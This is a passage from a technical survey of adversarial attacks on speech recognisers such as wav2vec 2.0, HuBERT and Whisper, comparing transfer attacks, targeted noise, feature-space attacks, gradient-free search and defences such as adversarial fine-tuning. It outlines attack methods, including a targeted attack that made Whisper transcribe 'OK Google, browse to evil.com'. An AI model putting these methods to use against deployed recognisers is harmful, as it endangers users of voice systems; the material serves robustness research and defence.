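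Noise computed on another model often did more harm than the genetic search. On the large wav2vec model, the search reached a WER of only 11% at 20 dB, while noise from the base model reached 46% with about a third of the energy. On the transformer encoder-decoder, noise from an unrelated LSTM also did more harm than the search (34% against 22%), although the search used the target's loss and the transfer attack had no access to the target. On the LSTM encoder-decoder, however, the genetic search did more harm than the noise from the transformer, which was quieter.

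Olivier and Raj generated the noise that served as a rough baseline for the genetic search without transcripts or a fine-tuned recogniser. They used the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base network and chose the noise $\delta$ to maximise $\|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the noisy and clean audio. At 20 dB, this noise raised the WER of the 960-hour base model to 96% and of the 100-hour one to 82%. At 30 dB, the figures were still 49% and 29%. The WER of the large model, which has a separate encoder, reached only 10% at 20 dB and barely changed at 30 dB.

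The large model was therefore safe from noise computed on the pretrained base network but not from noise computed on the fine-tuned version. This is probably because the two attacks had different goals. The first changed the network's representation of the speech, which can change in ways specific to one set of weights. PGD raised the error on the transcript, which both models have to produce from the same speech.

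### Targeted transfer between self-supervised models

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, designed an attack to transfer to other models. They computed the noise on two surrogates at once, a large wav2vec 2.0 and a large HuBERT, by minimising the sum of their losses on the attacker's sentence. They ran 10,000 steps and kept the version of the noise that worked best on a third self-supervised model, data2vec.

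They also left dropout on. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network, usually only during training, so the noise had to work on a slightly different network at every step. Without dropout, the attack made faster progress on the surrogate but no longer worked on other models, so the noise that works best in a white-box attack can transfer poorly.

Olivier and colleagues altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings, each three to seven seconds long, and matched each with a target sentence of similar length, such as "So you are not a grave digger then". They report an average SNR of 30 dB. Their targeted success rate is one minus the WER against the target sentence, so 80.9% means that about four words in five matched the target, not that 80.9% of sentences matched it completely. Untargeted success is the WER against the real transcript, capped at 100%.

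| Target | Speech used in self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT extra-large | Libri-Light, as for the surrogates | 80.9% | 100% |
| data2vec large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
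| M-CTC large | none | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | none | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | none | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain recurrent model | none | 5.9% | 86.4% |

The attack gave substantial control over models pretrained on the same kind of audiobook speech as the surrogates, some control over models pretrained on other data, and almost none over models without self-supervised pretraining.

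The untargeted figures for this last group are surprisingly high. The attack raised the SpeechBrain transformer's WER from 2.3% to 90.6%, but in Olivier and Raj's earlier test, noise from a pretrained wav2vec network at 30 dB had almost no effect on a transformer from the same toolkit. The difference may be because the newer attack is much stronger. The noise may also have been louder than the reported SNR suggests. The attack could change each sample by up to 0.015, and if typical speech has an amplitude of 0.05, noise at this cap throughout would give an SNR of only about 10 dB. An average of 30 dB is possible only if the noise stayed far below the cap, which the attack's penalty on loudness may have ensured. Olivier and colleagues published the altered recordings, so others can check the SNR.

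To test whether pretraining was responsible, they trained wav2vec 2.0 networks on 960 hours of transcribed speech without pretraining. The base version had a clean WER of 11.3%, almost the same as the 11.1% of a pretrained base model given only 10 hours of transcribed speech. They attacked both with noise from pretrained large models and measured the percentage of characters that matched the attacker's sentence, where a score below about 20% means no real success. The pretrained model scored 43%, and the one without pretraining scored 7 to 11%. Because the two targets have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, this comparison is the best evidence that self-supervised pretraining helps targeted noise to transfer.

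Pretraining alone, however, does not make a model a good surrogate. Noise computed on the 10-hour model scored only 13% and 6% on the two large models, compared with 45% and 29% for noise from the 960-hour version of the same network.

Olivier and colleagues attribute the results to the cues that models learn. Speech contains many redundant cues, and a model that only learns to transcribe can use any sufficient set of them, so two such models may rely on different cues. Self-supervised models learn to predict hidden speech during pretraining, which should require many more cues, so two of them should have more cues in common. To make a model output a whole sentence of the attacker's choice, an attack has to exploit many cues at once, so it transfers only if the two models share many of them.

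They did not measure this overlap, but they tested whether less specific goals transfer better. On five small recognisers without pretraining, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. Noise made using one model worked on the other four 18% of the time on average. Earlier work on whole target sentences had found no transfer between Deep Speech 2 models, even when they differed only in their random starting point. With an image classifier, transfer also fell, from over 30% to near chance, as the researchers specified more of its ranking of possible labels, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%.

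### From wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT, but not to Whisper

Xie and colleagues tested whether an attack on live speech transfers between recognisers. The attacker records the first one to four seconds, transcribes them, and uses a language model to predict the next words. A small generator network converts the recorded sound and the text into three seconds of noise, which the attacker adds to the speech that follows. The researchers trained the generator with gradients from one recogniser and then ran it unchanged against others, with noise at 20 dB.

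| Speech recorded first | wav2vec 2.0 generator on wav2vec 2.0 | Same generator on HuBERT | HuBERT generator on HuBERT | Same generator on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |

Both recognisers have a clean WER of about 2%. The noise covers only three seconds, but the WER counts the whole recording. In a ten-second recording at a steady pace, getting every word in that window wrong would give a WER of about 30%, so 19% on HuBERT is serious damage. These figures are also for an attacker who can compute the noise instantly. With a delay of half a second, the best result on wav2vec 2.0 itself fell from 35.6% to 16.3% for the same one-second recording, and the real system took 0.6 seconds on average.

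Noise from wav2vec 2.0 harmed HuBERT more than noise from HuBERT harmed wav2vec 2.0. Xie and colleagues suggest that wav2vec's pretraining produces weaknesses that generalise better, but the wav2vec generator may simply have been stronger to begin with. After one second of speech, it added about 34 points on its own model and 17 on HuBERT, while the HuBERT generator added 19 on its own model and 10 on wav2vec 2.0, so about half of the damage carried over in both directions. The proportions are similar after three and four seconds, and only the two-second result for HuBERT does not fit this pattern. In the targeted tests by Olivier and colleagues, a large HuBERT was the best surrogate by a wide margin, which is another reason to doubt that wav2vec 2.0 is always the better choice.

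Neither the complete attack nor its variants had much effect on Whisper-small. Four versions all left its WER within about 1.5 points of the clean figure of 4%. Xie and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the cause lay in Whisper, and they gave three explanations:

- Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound.
- Its far larger collection of transcribed speech may have made its representations less sensitive to local distortions.
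- Its spectrogram input differs from the raw waveform that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT share.

These explanations are plausible, but Whisper-small differs from the surrogate in all three respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sharing an input and output method evidently isn't enough for targeted noise to transfer, because the wav2vec networks without pretraining resisted it despite having the same waveform input and CTC output as the pretrained ones. The noise level also matters, since much louder patterns that Reif and colleagues evolved on wav2vec 2.0 did cause errors on Whisper.

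### Changing speech features instead of adding noise

The feature attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* works in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The attacker first passes the recording $x$ through WavLM, a self-supervised model that represents speech by a list of features for each short frame. They alter these features slightly and convert them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform:

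$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta)$$

Here $E$ is WavLM, $V$ is the vocoder and $\delta$ is the change to the features, limited to a tenth of their overall size. The attacker computes gradients through Whisper-small and the vocoder to find the $\delta$ that makes the correct transcript least likely. The objective also penalises abrupt changes between frames and excess high-frequency sound.

The altered speech produced a WER of 75.4% on Whisper-small itself, 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% on HuBERT. The 26.6-point lead over the best earlier attack is an average over unseen models like the last three.

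Most of the earlier attacks did little to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT when computed on Whisper-small. Xie and colleagues similarly found that ordinary waveform noise transfers poorly in the other direction, from the self-supervised CTC models to Whisper. The feature attack may do better because WavLM's pretraining resembles HuBERT's. Its gradients come from Whisper, but they can only change the recording through the kind of features that the targets are likely to use. Repeating the attack with features from an unrelated model would test this explanation.

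The size of the improvement is uncertain. A vocoder rebuilds the entire waveform, which makes SNR a poor measure of the change, so the researchers matched attacks by automatic speech-quality scores instead. Among the settings that scored at least 2.5, they chose those that did the most damage to the surrogate. The dropout experiment showed that an attack can do better on the surrogate but transfer worse, so this procedure may have made the earlier attacks less effective on other models, although one of them used a method developed to improve transfer.

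The listening test is more convincing than the one for GATAS, the search inside a speech synthesiser, because people had to write down what they heard. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.5%, so the attack had not simply changed the spoken words. They also judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals when comparing them in pairs. The vocoder alone caused little of the damage on Whisper-small. When the adversarial part of the objective was removed, the WER fell to 6.6%, compared with 4.8% on untouched speech.

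### From a public model to private versions of it

Nafez and colleagues tested the case in which the surrogate is most like the target. In this case, an organisation downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on its own recordings and keeps the result private. The attacker has the public model but never queries the private one.

They fine-tuned four models (Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and the billion-parameter multilingual model MMS) on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech. They used the public version of each model to compute untargeted noise and tested it on the fine-tuned version. They kept the SNR at or above 27 dB, which limits the noise to about 4.5% of the speech's amplitude.

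Across the twelve combinations of model and language, the average WER of the private models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The lowest result was 68.4%, for Whisper-large-v3-turbo in Polish. Fine-tuning gave some protection, since the same noise produced an average WER of about 136% on the public models, but the private models' transcripts were still useless.

Extra words account for some of these high figures. The character error rate rose from 4.3% to 48.3%, so many of the wrong words probably kept some of their letters. Whisper sometimes repeated itself or wrote fluent text unrelated to the speech. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by a thank-you for watching. The CTC models more often broke words into misspelled fragments.

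More fine-tuning hardly helped. Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the WER under attack fell by four or five points, to about 82%. They made a single pass through this data, so longer or more aggressive training might separate the models further, but an organisation can't assume that a large private dataset will do so.

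The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which adds noisy recordings to the training set and teaches the model to transcribe them correctly. In the standard version, the defender computes the noise on the model in training. This protects against a white-box attacker and tries to make the model less sensitive in every direction. Nafez and colleagues instead concentrated on noise that an attacker could compute from the public model. Their defence, TransferBreaker, minimises

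$$L_t(x) + 4\,L_t(x+\delta) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the private model's error on the clean recording, and the second is its error on the noisy one. In the third, $h_t(x+\delta)$ is the output of the private model's encoder on the noisy recording, $h_b(x)$ is the output of the public model's encoder on the clean one, and $d$ is the number of values compared. This term pulls the private model's internal representation of noisy speech towards the public model's representation of clean speech. On average, half of the training steps compute the noise $\delta$ from the public model's gradients alone. The rest use a mixture of both models' gradients, to cover weaknesses that survive fine-tuning.

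The defence reduced the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. The WER on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. Training Whisper-medium this way took about twelve times as long per pass through the data as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished recogniser runs no slower.

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who uses the original public model. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to another copy of the public model and use the result as a surrogate. The table shows the WER of the defended models for attackers who know progressively more.

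| Surrogate | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Copy with the same defence, different training data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Copy with the same defence and training data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The private model itself (white-box) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

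Much of the protection depends on the attacker choosing the wrong surrogate. Attacks that use a defended copy trained on different data produce a WER 16 to 23 points higher than attacks that use the public model, and within about 14 points of a white-box attack. Against attacks using such copies, TransferBreaker's average WER over six settings was 43.1%, compared with 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. The experiments have no error bars, so this difference is too small to show that TransferBreaker is better against these attacks.

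### What the surrogate and target have in common

Noise generated with wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper at 20 dB, but private versions of Whisper failed under quieter noise generated with the public model they were based on. The private versions had the same kind of decoder and spectrogram input as Whisper-small, and had inherited Whisper's training on a huge collection of speech. These features may help against noise from an unrelated model, but they offered little protection when the attacker had a closely related one.

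The results on untargeted waveform noise can be arranged by how much the two models share.

| In common | Example | SNR | Clean WER | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights before fine-tuning | Public model to private version, average (Nafez and colleagues) | at least 27 dB | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Pretrained encoder | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours to 960 hours (Olivier and Raj) | 25 dB | 3.5% | 84.4% |
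| Pretraining method, but not weights | wav2vec 2.0 base to large (Olivier and Raj) | 25 dB | 2.9% | 45.9% |
| Waveform input, CTC and self-supervised pretraining | wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT (Xie and colleagues) | 20 dB in a three-second window | about 2% | up to 19.1% |
| None of these | wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper-small (Xie and colleagues) | 20 dB in a three-second window | about 4% | at most about 5.5% |

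Attacks transfer most reliably between models that share weights. With shared weights, quiet noise ruined the transcripts of both old and new designs, including the pair of LSTMs. Without them, similar pretraining still helps, especially if the attacker wants to choose the words in the transcript.

The lower rows are harder to compare because Xie and colleagues altered only part of each recording and used a generator rather than optimising the noise for each one. Their result for Whisper also doesn't apply to all unrelated models. Noise from the LSTM CTC model raised the transformer encoder-decoder's WER by 30 points, although the two have different architectures and share no weights. But both were trained on the same 960 hours of speech, which may have given them similar weaknesses.

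The role of input features remains the least certain. No experiment here compares two recognisers that differ only in whether they take a spectrogram or the raw waveform as input. The feature attack from Whisper-small raised the WER of both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to about 40%, which suggests that a difference in input does not reliably prevent an attack from transferring.

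## What makes the newer models harder to attack without gradients

Searching for harmful noise without gradients is inefficient on any recogniser. This inefficiency was just as great for DeepSpeech, so it doesn't explain why the search has become less effective on newer models.

### One direction among 160,000

A ten-second recording contains 160,000 samples, so one can treat it as a point in a space with 160,000 dimensions. A perturbation is a step away from that point. The length of the step is the loudness of the noise, and its direction is the shape of the noise. For a short step $\delta$, the formula that Nafez and colleagues used to analyse transfer attacks gives the change in the model's error as

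$$L(x+\delta)-L(x) \approx \|\nabla_x L\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the gradient. An attacker with gradients can step straight along the gradient. Then $\cos\theta = 1$, and the damage is as large as the loudness allows.

Now suppose the attacker picks a direction at random. Rotate the axes so that one of them points along the gradient, and take a step of length 1. The squares of its 160,000 coordinates add up to 1, and a random step favours no axis, so each square averages 1/160,000. The coordinate along the gradient is $\cos\theta$, and its typical size is

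$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{160{,}000}} = \frac{1}{400}$$

To first order, random noise therefore does about 1/400 of the worst possible damage at the same loudness, and half the time it lowers the error. To match the worst case, the attacker would need noise with 400 times the amplitude, which is 52 dB louder.

Trying many random directions and keeping the best one helps little. Taori and colleagues' attack on DeepSpeech could use up to 300,000 queries for one recording, but the best of 300,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 1/90 with the gradient.

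Combining the results of many queries to estimate the gradient works better. Changing one sample at a time, as Taori and colleagues did in the last stage of their attack, gives the whole gradient after about 160,000 queries. Measuring the error along only $k$ random directions at right angles to each other gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{k/160{,}000}$. The cosine is about 1/10 after 1,600 queries and 1/2 after 40,000. But the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the attacker has to estimate it repeatedly. Imitating a 200-step PGD attack by changing one sample at a time would take 32 million queries.

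These figures assume that the attacker can read the model's error precisely. If the attacker sees only the transcript, most small changes to the audio have no visible effect.

An attacker can reduce this problem by searching a smaller space. The typical cosine is 1/80 for Reif and colleagues' universal patterns, which had 6,400 adjustable numbers, and about 1/5 for a GATAS search with 30 phoneme weights. But the smaller space may leave out the most harmful directions. Kenansville and transfer attacks avoid the original problem because neither searches at random.

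The factor of 400 depends on the length of the recording, not on the recogniser, so it is the same for ten seconds of speech on DeepSpeech and on Whisper. A smaller gradient would reduce the effects of random noise and worst-case noise by the same proportion.

Ordinary noise nevertheless harms recognisers more than the first-order formula suggests. Averaged over random directions, the slope contributes nothing, because the increases and decreases cancel. What remains is the curvature:

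$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big] \approx \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)/N$ is the average curvature over all directions. Training on noisy speech can lower this average while leaving a few very steep directions among the 160,000. A recogniser can therefore become much more tolerant of typical noise without becoming much safer against the worst case. Whisper seems to be an example of this.

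### Whisper under white noise and under gradients

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked nine versions of Whisper and, for comparison, a SpeechBrain transformer trained on LibriSpeech. They ran untargeted PGD for 200 steps on each of 75 LibriSpeech recordings. They also measured the WER under random white noise with as much energy as the speech (0 dB). The table gives their results for the five multilingual versions.

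| Recogniser | Parameters | Clean WER | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
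| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper small is the closest match to the SpeechBrain model in size and clean accuracy. Its WER was 37 points lower under white noise, but the two were within two points under PGD. Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's training had not improved its robustness to untargeted attacks. The English-only version of Whisper small had a WER about nine points lower than the SpeechBrain model under PGD, so the training may have helped modestly, but 75 recordings are too few to be sure.

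On Whisper, PGD noise at 40 dB did about as much damage as white noise at 0 dB, with a ten-thousandth of the energy. On the SpeechBrain model, white noise at 0 dB did more damage than PGD noise at 35 dB. The gap between typical and worst-case noise is therefore wider on Whisper, mainly because Whisper tolerates typical noise much better. Both gaps are smaller than the 52 dB from the geometric argument, but that argument holds only for small steps, and white noise at 0 dB is a very large step.

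Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The standard Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble doing this. The first word-piece of the transcript was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the attack's objective. The modified attack succeeded on 53% to 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. Testing only the standard attack would have made Whisper look considerably more robust than it is.

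### Size and training data

Whisper's multilingual models were trained on the same speech data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. From the tiny model to the large one, the WER fell from 93% to 33% under white noise and from 96% to 34% under PGD at 40 dB. Size helped against both, but the large model still got about a third of words wrong under nearly inaudible noise, so it is hardly secure.

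Larger Whisper models' apparent gain in robustness to PGD may partly reflect a weakness in the attack. These models are also deeper, and Olivier and Raj had earlier suspected that depth makes gradients less useful to an attacker. Results from the targeted attack are mixed. It needed louder noise on larger multilingual models, with the signal-to-noise ratio falling from 37 dB on tiny to 27 dB on large, but the ratio stayed at about 39 to 41 dB across all sizes of the English-only models.

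*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison, with 114 test conditions including background noise, echo, accents, filters and special effects. It also has two white-box attacks, PGD on each recording and a universal perturbation computed with gradients, but no gradient-free attack.

The table gives some of the LibriSpeech results. For the two kinds of ordinary noise, Shah and colleagues divided WER degradation by an estimate of how much the noise lowered sound quality, so these scores are not percentage points. The PGD column gives WER degradation in percentage points, averaged over noise levels from 40 dB down to 10 dB. Lower is better in all three columns.

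| Recogniser | Parameters | Hours of speech | Everyday noise | White noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | 86 million | 960 | 26.2 | 28.9 | 62.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 95 million | 960 | 18.9 | 36.4 | 53.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 960 | 14.4 | 28.2 | 44.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | 317 million | 63,000 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 61.0 |
| HuBERT large | 317 million | 60,000 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
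| HuBERT extra-large | 964 million | 60,000 | 11.1 | 16.3 | 54.4 |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 680,000 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 96.7 |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 680,000 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 71.1 |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 680,000 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 51.9 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 680,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 43.6 |
| Canary (Nvidia) | 1,000 million | 85,000 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 61.7 |

This test is one of the few to include both Deep Speech 2 and its successors. In everyday noise, Deep Speech 2 did worse than every newer model in the table, usually by a wide margin. Under PGD, Canary and the robust wav2vec model lost almost as many points as Deep Speech 2, and Whisper small and base lost more. The newer models therefore have a consistent advantage in everyday noise, but not against an attacker with gradients.

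Shah and colleagues fitted lines through the results of all the models they tested and found that robustness improved with size, while the hours of training speech had only a minor influence. They concluded that small models are less robust than large ones even when they are trained on much more data. For example, Canary, the larger model, did far better in noise than Whisper base, though it was trained on an eighth as much speech.

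Larger models did not always do better. HuBERT extra-large has thirteen times as many parameters as Whisper base but did worse in both kinds of noise. It also did worse than HuBERT large on all three measures. The fitted lines also treat all hours of training speech as equal, even though HuBERT's 60,000 hours had no transcripts and Whisper's 680,000 did.

The two large wav2vec models isolate the effect of data better. They are the same size and both were fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, but the robust version was trained on about 65 times as much speech in total. Its score in white noise was roughly half that of the ordinary version. Under PGD, it lost 61 points and the ordinary version lost 44. On recordings of TED talks, the benchmark's other English test set for these attacks, both lost 18. The extra speech made the model more tolerant of noise but gave it no advantage against an attacker with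 gradients.

This contrast looks even sharper in averages over the whole benchmark. Among the nine English models that Shah and colleagues feature, wav2vec 2.0 large was the worst under ordinary disturbances and the best under PGD. Its lead under PGD comes from the TED talks, but on LibriSpeech alone it did about as well as Whisper large.

Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed on how much size matters. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that size made little difference to white-box attacks on four networks that clean up noisy speech. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found something closer to Shah and colleagues' result for image classifiers. They tested 36 models on pictures altered with masks, corruptions and changes of style, none of which require gradients. Attack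 success fell by an average of 13.4% for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2% for each tenfold increase in data. This is only a parallel to speech recognisers, since a coloured grid laid over a photograph has little in common with evolved noise at 20 dB, and the larger image models also tended to have more training data.

The same comparison is missing for evolutionary search on speech. In the seven-model test, the search added 13 points to the 960-hour wav2vec 2.0 base model and 8 to the large one, which fits the idea that larger models are harder to attack. There is no equivalent for Whisper. Reif and colleagues attacked the base version, and Wilbrand Peña and colleagues chose tiny partly because it takes little compute to run, which let them test more candidates in the time they had.

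### Training on noise

Variety in the training data may matter more than quantity. Pizzi and colleagues tested this by training the same four designs on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without added disturbances such as changes of speed, background noise and echo. They then measured how many points everyday noise added to each model's WER, and how well the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack worked. The SNR here is segmental.

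| Model | Added by noise, plain training | Added by noise, disturbed training | Attack success and SNR, plain training | Attack success and SNR, disturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 5,000 word-pieces | 11.4 points | 3.0 points | 88%, 9.3 dB | 74%, 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 1,000 word-pieces | 11.9 points | 4.3 points | 98%, 19.4 dB | 96%, 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 10.0 points | 10.3 points | 100%, 28.9 dB | 100%, 27.6 dB |
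| wav2vec 2.0 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 100%, 18.5 dB | 100%, 18.3 dB |

Training on disturbed speech removed about three quarters of the errors that noise added to the first recurrent model and just under two thirds of those it added to the second. It also made the gradient attack on these models slightly harder. The attacker needed noise about 3 dB louder but still succeeded most of the time. Pizzi and colleagues recommend such training as routine protection against both noise and attacks. The table supports this, though nearly all of the benefit is against ordinary noise.

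Training on noise didn't improve the transformer in either respect, so the method doesn't always work. Wav2vec 2.0 had little room to improve because it already tolerated noise. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that this is because its pretraining data included noisy recordings.

### Self-supervised pretraining

In the seven-model test, all the recognisers learned from the same 960 hours of audio, and the genetic search did least damage to the ones with self-supervised pretraining. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Wav2vec 2.0 base has 95 million parameters, while the SpeechBrain transformer that Olivier and Raj later compared with Whisper has 165 million. If the test's transformers were about that size, the search did less damage to wav2vec 2.0 base even though it was smaller.

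Pretraining is therefore the best-supported explanation for that result, but nobody has isolated its effect. The wav2vec models also differ from the transformers in taking the raw waveform as input and in outputting characters instead of word-pieces. In the benchmark, wav2vec 2.0 large, pretrained on 960 hours of speech, did no better than Deep Speech 2 in white noise, and the base version did worse. Pizzi and colleagues' more tolerant wav2vec model came from a version pretrained on far more audio. So noise tolerance may depend more on the pretraining audio than on pretraining itself.

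Olivier, Abdullah and Raj's two matched wav2vec networks, one pretrained and one not, have so far been tested only with noise generated using other models. Running a genetic search on both at the same noise level would be a better test of how much pretraining contributes, and it would be easy to set up.

### Repairing words from context

Xie and colleagues credited Whisper's decoder with using context to override damaged sound, which would also help it resist gradient-free search. If noise blurs "signed" in "please send the signed contract", the surrounding words narrow down what the word could be.

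The measurements give little support to this idea as an explanation for the trend. In the seven-model test, the genetic search did slightly more damage to encoder-decoders than to the same encoders alone. In the benchmark, encoder-decoders as a group did better than CTC models under ordinary disturbances but worse under white-box attacks. Even their advantage under ordinary disturbances is hard to attribute to the decoder, because the group includes Whisper and Canary, which were also trained on the most transcribed speech.

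Some newer recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. They convert the speech into tokens meant to capture what the speaker said, and the language model works from these. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* reports an attack that corrupts the tokens. Over 11 combinations of dataset and model, the attack caused an average WER of 58.3%, compared with 38.7% and 16.8% for two earlier attacks. According to the paper, the language model could hardly recover the meaning once the tokens were wrong, and it made the errors worse by relying less on the audio and more on the text.

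This is a transfer attack that uses gradients, so it doesn't show whether a language model helps against evolutionary search. A language model might still use context to repair the scattered errors that a weak search causes. But the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable decoder makes a recogniser safe.

### A universal pattern that Whisper resists and one that it does not

The benchmark's second white-box attack uses gradients to compute one perturbation for all recordings, which Reif and colleagues tried to do without them. On LibriSpeech, it added 12 to 46 points to the WER of four wav2vec models but only 2 to 8 points to that of Whisper small, medium and large. A single noise pattern that disrupts Whisper's transcription is therefore hard to find even with gradients. Reif and colleagues' search got poor feedback from Whisper, but its weak result may also partly reflect a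 real difference between the models.

Olivier and Raj did find an effective universal pattern by attacking Whisper's language detector instead, which the multilingual versions run first unless the user specifies the language. Using gradients and 70 training sentences, they computed one 30-second perturbation that pushed the detector towards Serbian. At almost 40 dB, it added 20 to 40 points to Whisper medium's WER on new sentences in all the languages they tested.

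The detector picks one language from a fixed list, so it is a much simpler target than a full transcript and closer to the ten-word network on which genetic search first succeeded. Olivier and Raj used gradients, so it is unknown whether an evolutionary search could find such a pattern. An attacker who scored candidates by the detector's probabilities would at least avoid the problem of transcripts that don't change.

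### Do these attacks act like ordinary noise?

One hypothesis would explain much of this. A search that only weakly approximates the gradient adds noise that is mostly random with respect to the model's weaknesses. The damage would then depend mainly on how well the model tolerates noise, and noise tolerance is what has improved most in newer models.

The models rank in the same order in Pizzi and colleagues' noise tests as under genetic search, which fits this explanation. So does Pizarro and colleagues' finding of no significant difference between running the genetic attack for 1,000 iterations and for 2,000. If the search had still been getting closer to the gradient, doubling its length should have helped noticeably. The result also makes it less likely that Olivier and Raj stopped their 2,000-iteration search too early, although a better search might not have stalled.

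Two results count against this. The search harmed the transformer encoder-decoder far more than did noise of about the same loudness computed for another model, and the 960-hour wav2vec models scored no better than Deep Speech 2 on white noise. But the white-noise benchmark averages scores across levels from 30 dB down to 0 dB, so its results may mostly reflect noise far louder than the genetic attack's.

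A fair test needs a control for each attacked recording. For a given model, let $\delta$ be the noise that the search evolved, and let $\delta'$ be noise with the same loudness and the same spread over time and frequency but no other connection to the recording. The useful quantity is the excess

$$E = \mathrm{WER}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{WER}(x+\delta')$$

If the hypothesis is right, $E$ should be small on both old and new models, and the decline in damage between them should appear in the second term. The hypothesis would be wrong if $E$ were large on older models and much smaller on newer ones, or if the search did very different amounts of damage to two models with the same WER under $\delta'$. Reif and colleagues' random patterns can't settle the question because they were probably much quieter than the evolved ones.

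Noise tolerance could also weaken a transcript-only search by giving it little feedback, as the slow fitness curves on Whisper suggest. The search's excess damage could then shrink on newer models even though harmful noise exists. Repeating the search with access to the model's error would show whether newer models are less vulnerable or the search lacks the feedback to find that noise.

Kenansville needs its own control because deleting faint tones is more like ordinary filtering than adding hiss. The benchmark has a group of tests that combines filters, lower sampling rates and heavy amplification. On LibriSpeech, Deep Speech 2 scored 37.9 in this group, wav2vec 2.0 large 24.7 and Whisper large 6.9 (lower is better). This agrees with the attack's decline on newer models. Pizarro and colleagues found it a genuine threat to them only at 10 dB, not at 15 or 25 dB. But Whisper base scored 63.6,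 far worse than Deep Speech 2. If the filters caused this rather than the amplification, Kenansville may still work well on small versions of Whisper.

Pizzi and colleagues' pairs of models would be good for testing the hypothesis about search. Training on disturbed speech removed most of the errors that ordinary noise added to the recurrent models, but raised the noise needed for the gradient attack by only about 3 dB. If genetic search acts mainly like noise, the training should reduce its damage by a similar proportion to the errors from ordinary noise. If the damage falls only slightly, tolerance of noise is not the main reason these attacks have weakened.

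## What a defender can assume about an attacker without gradients

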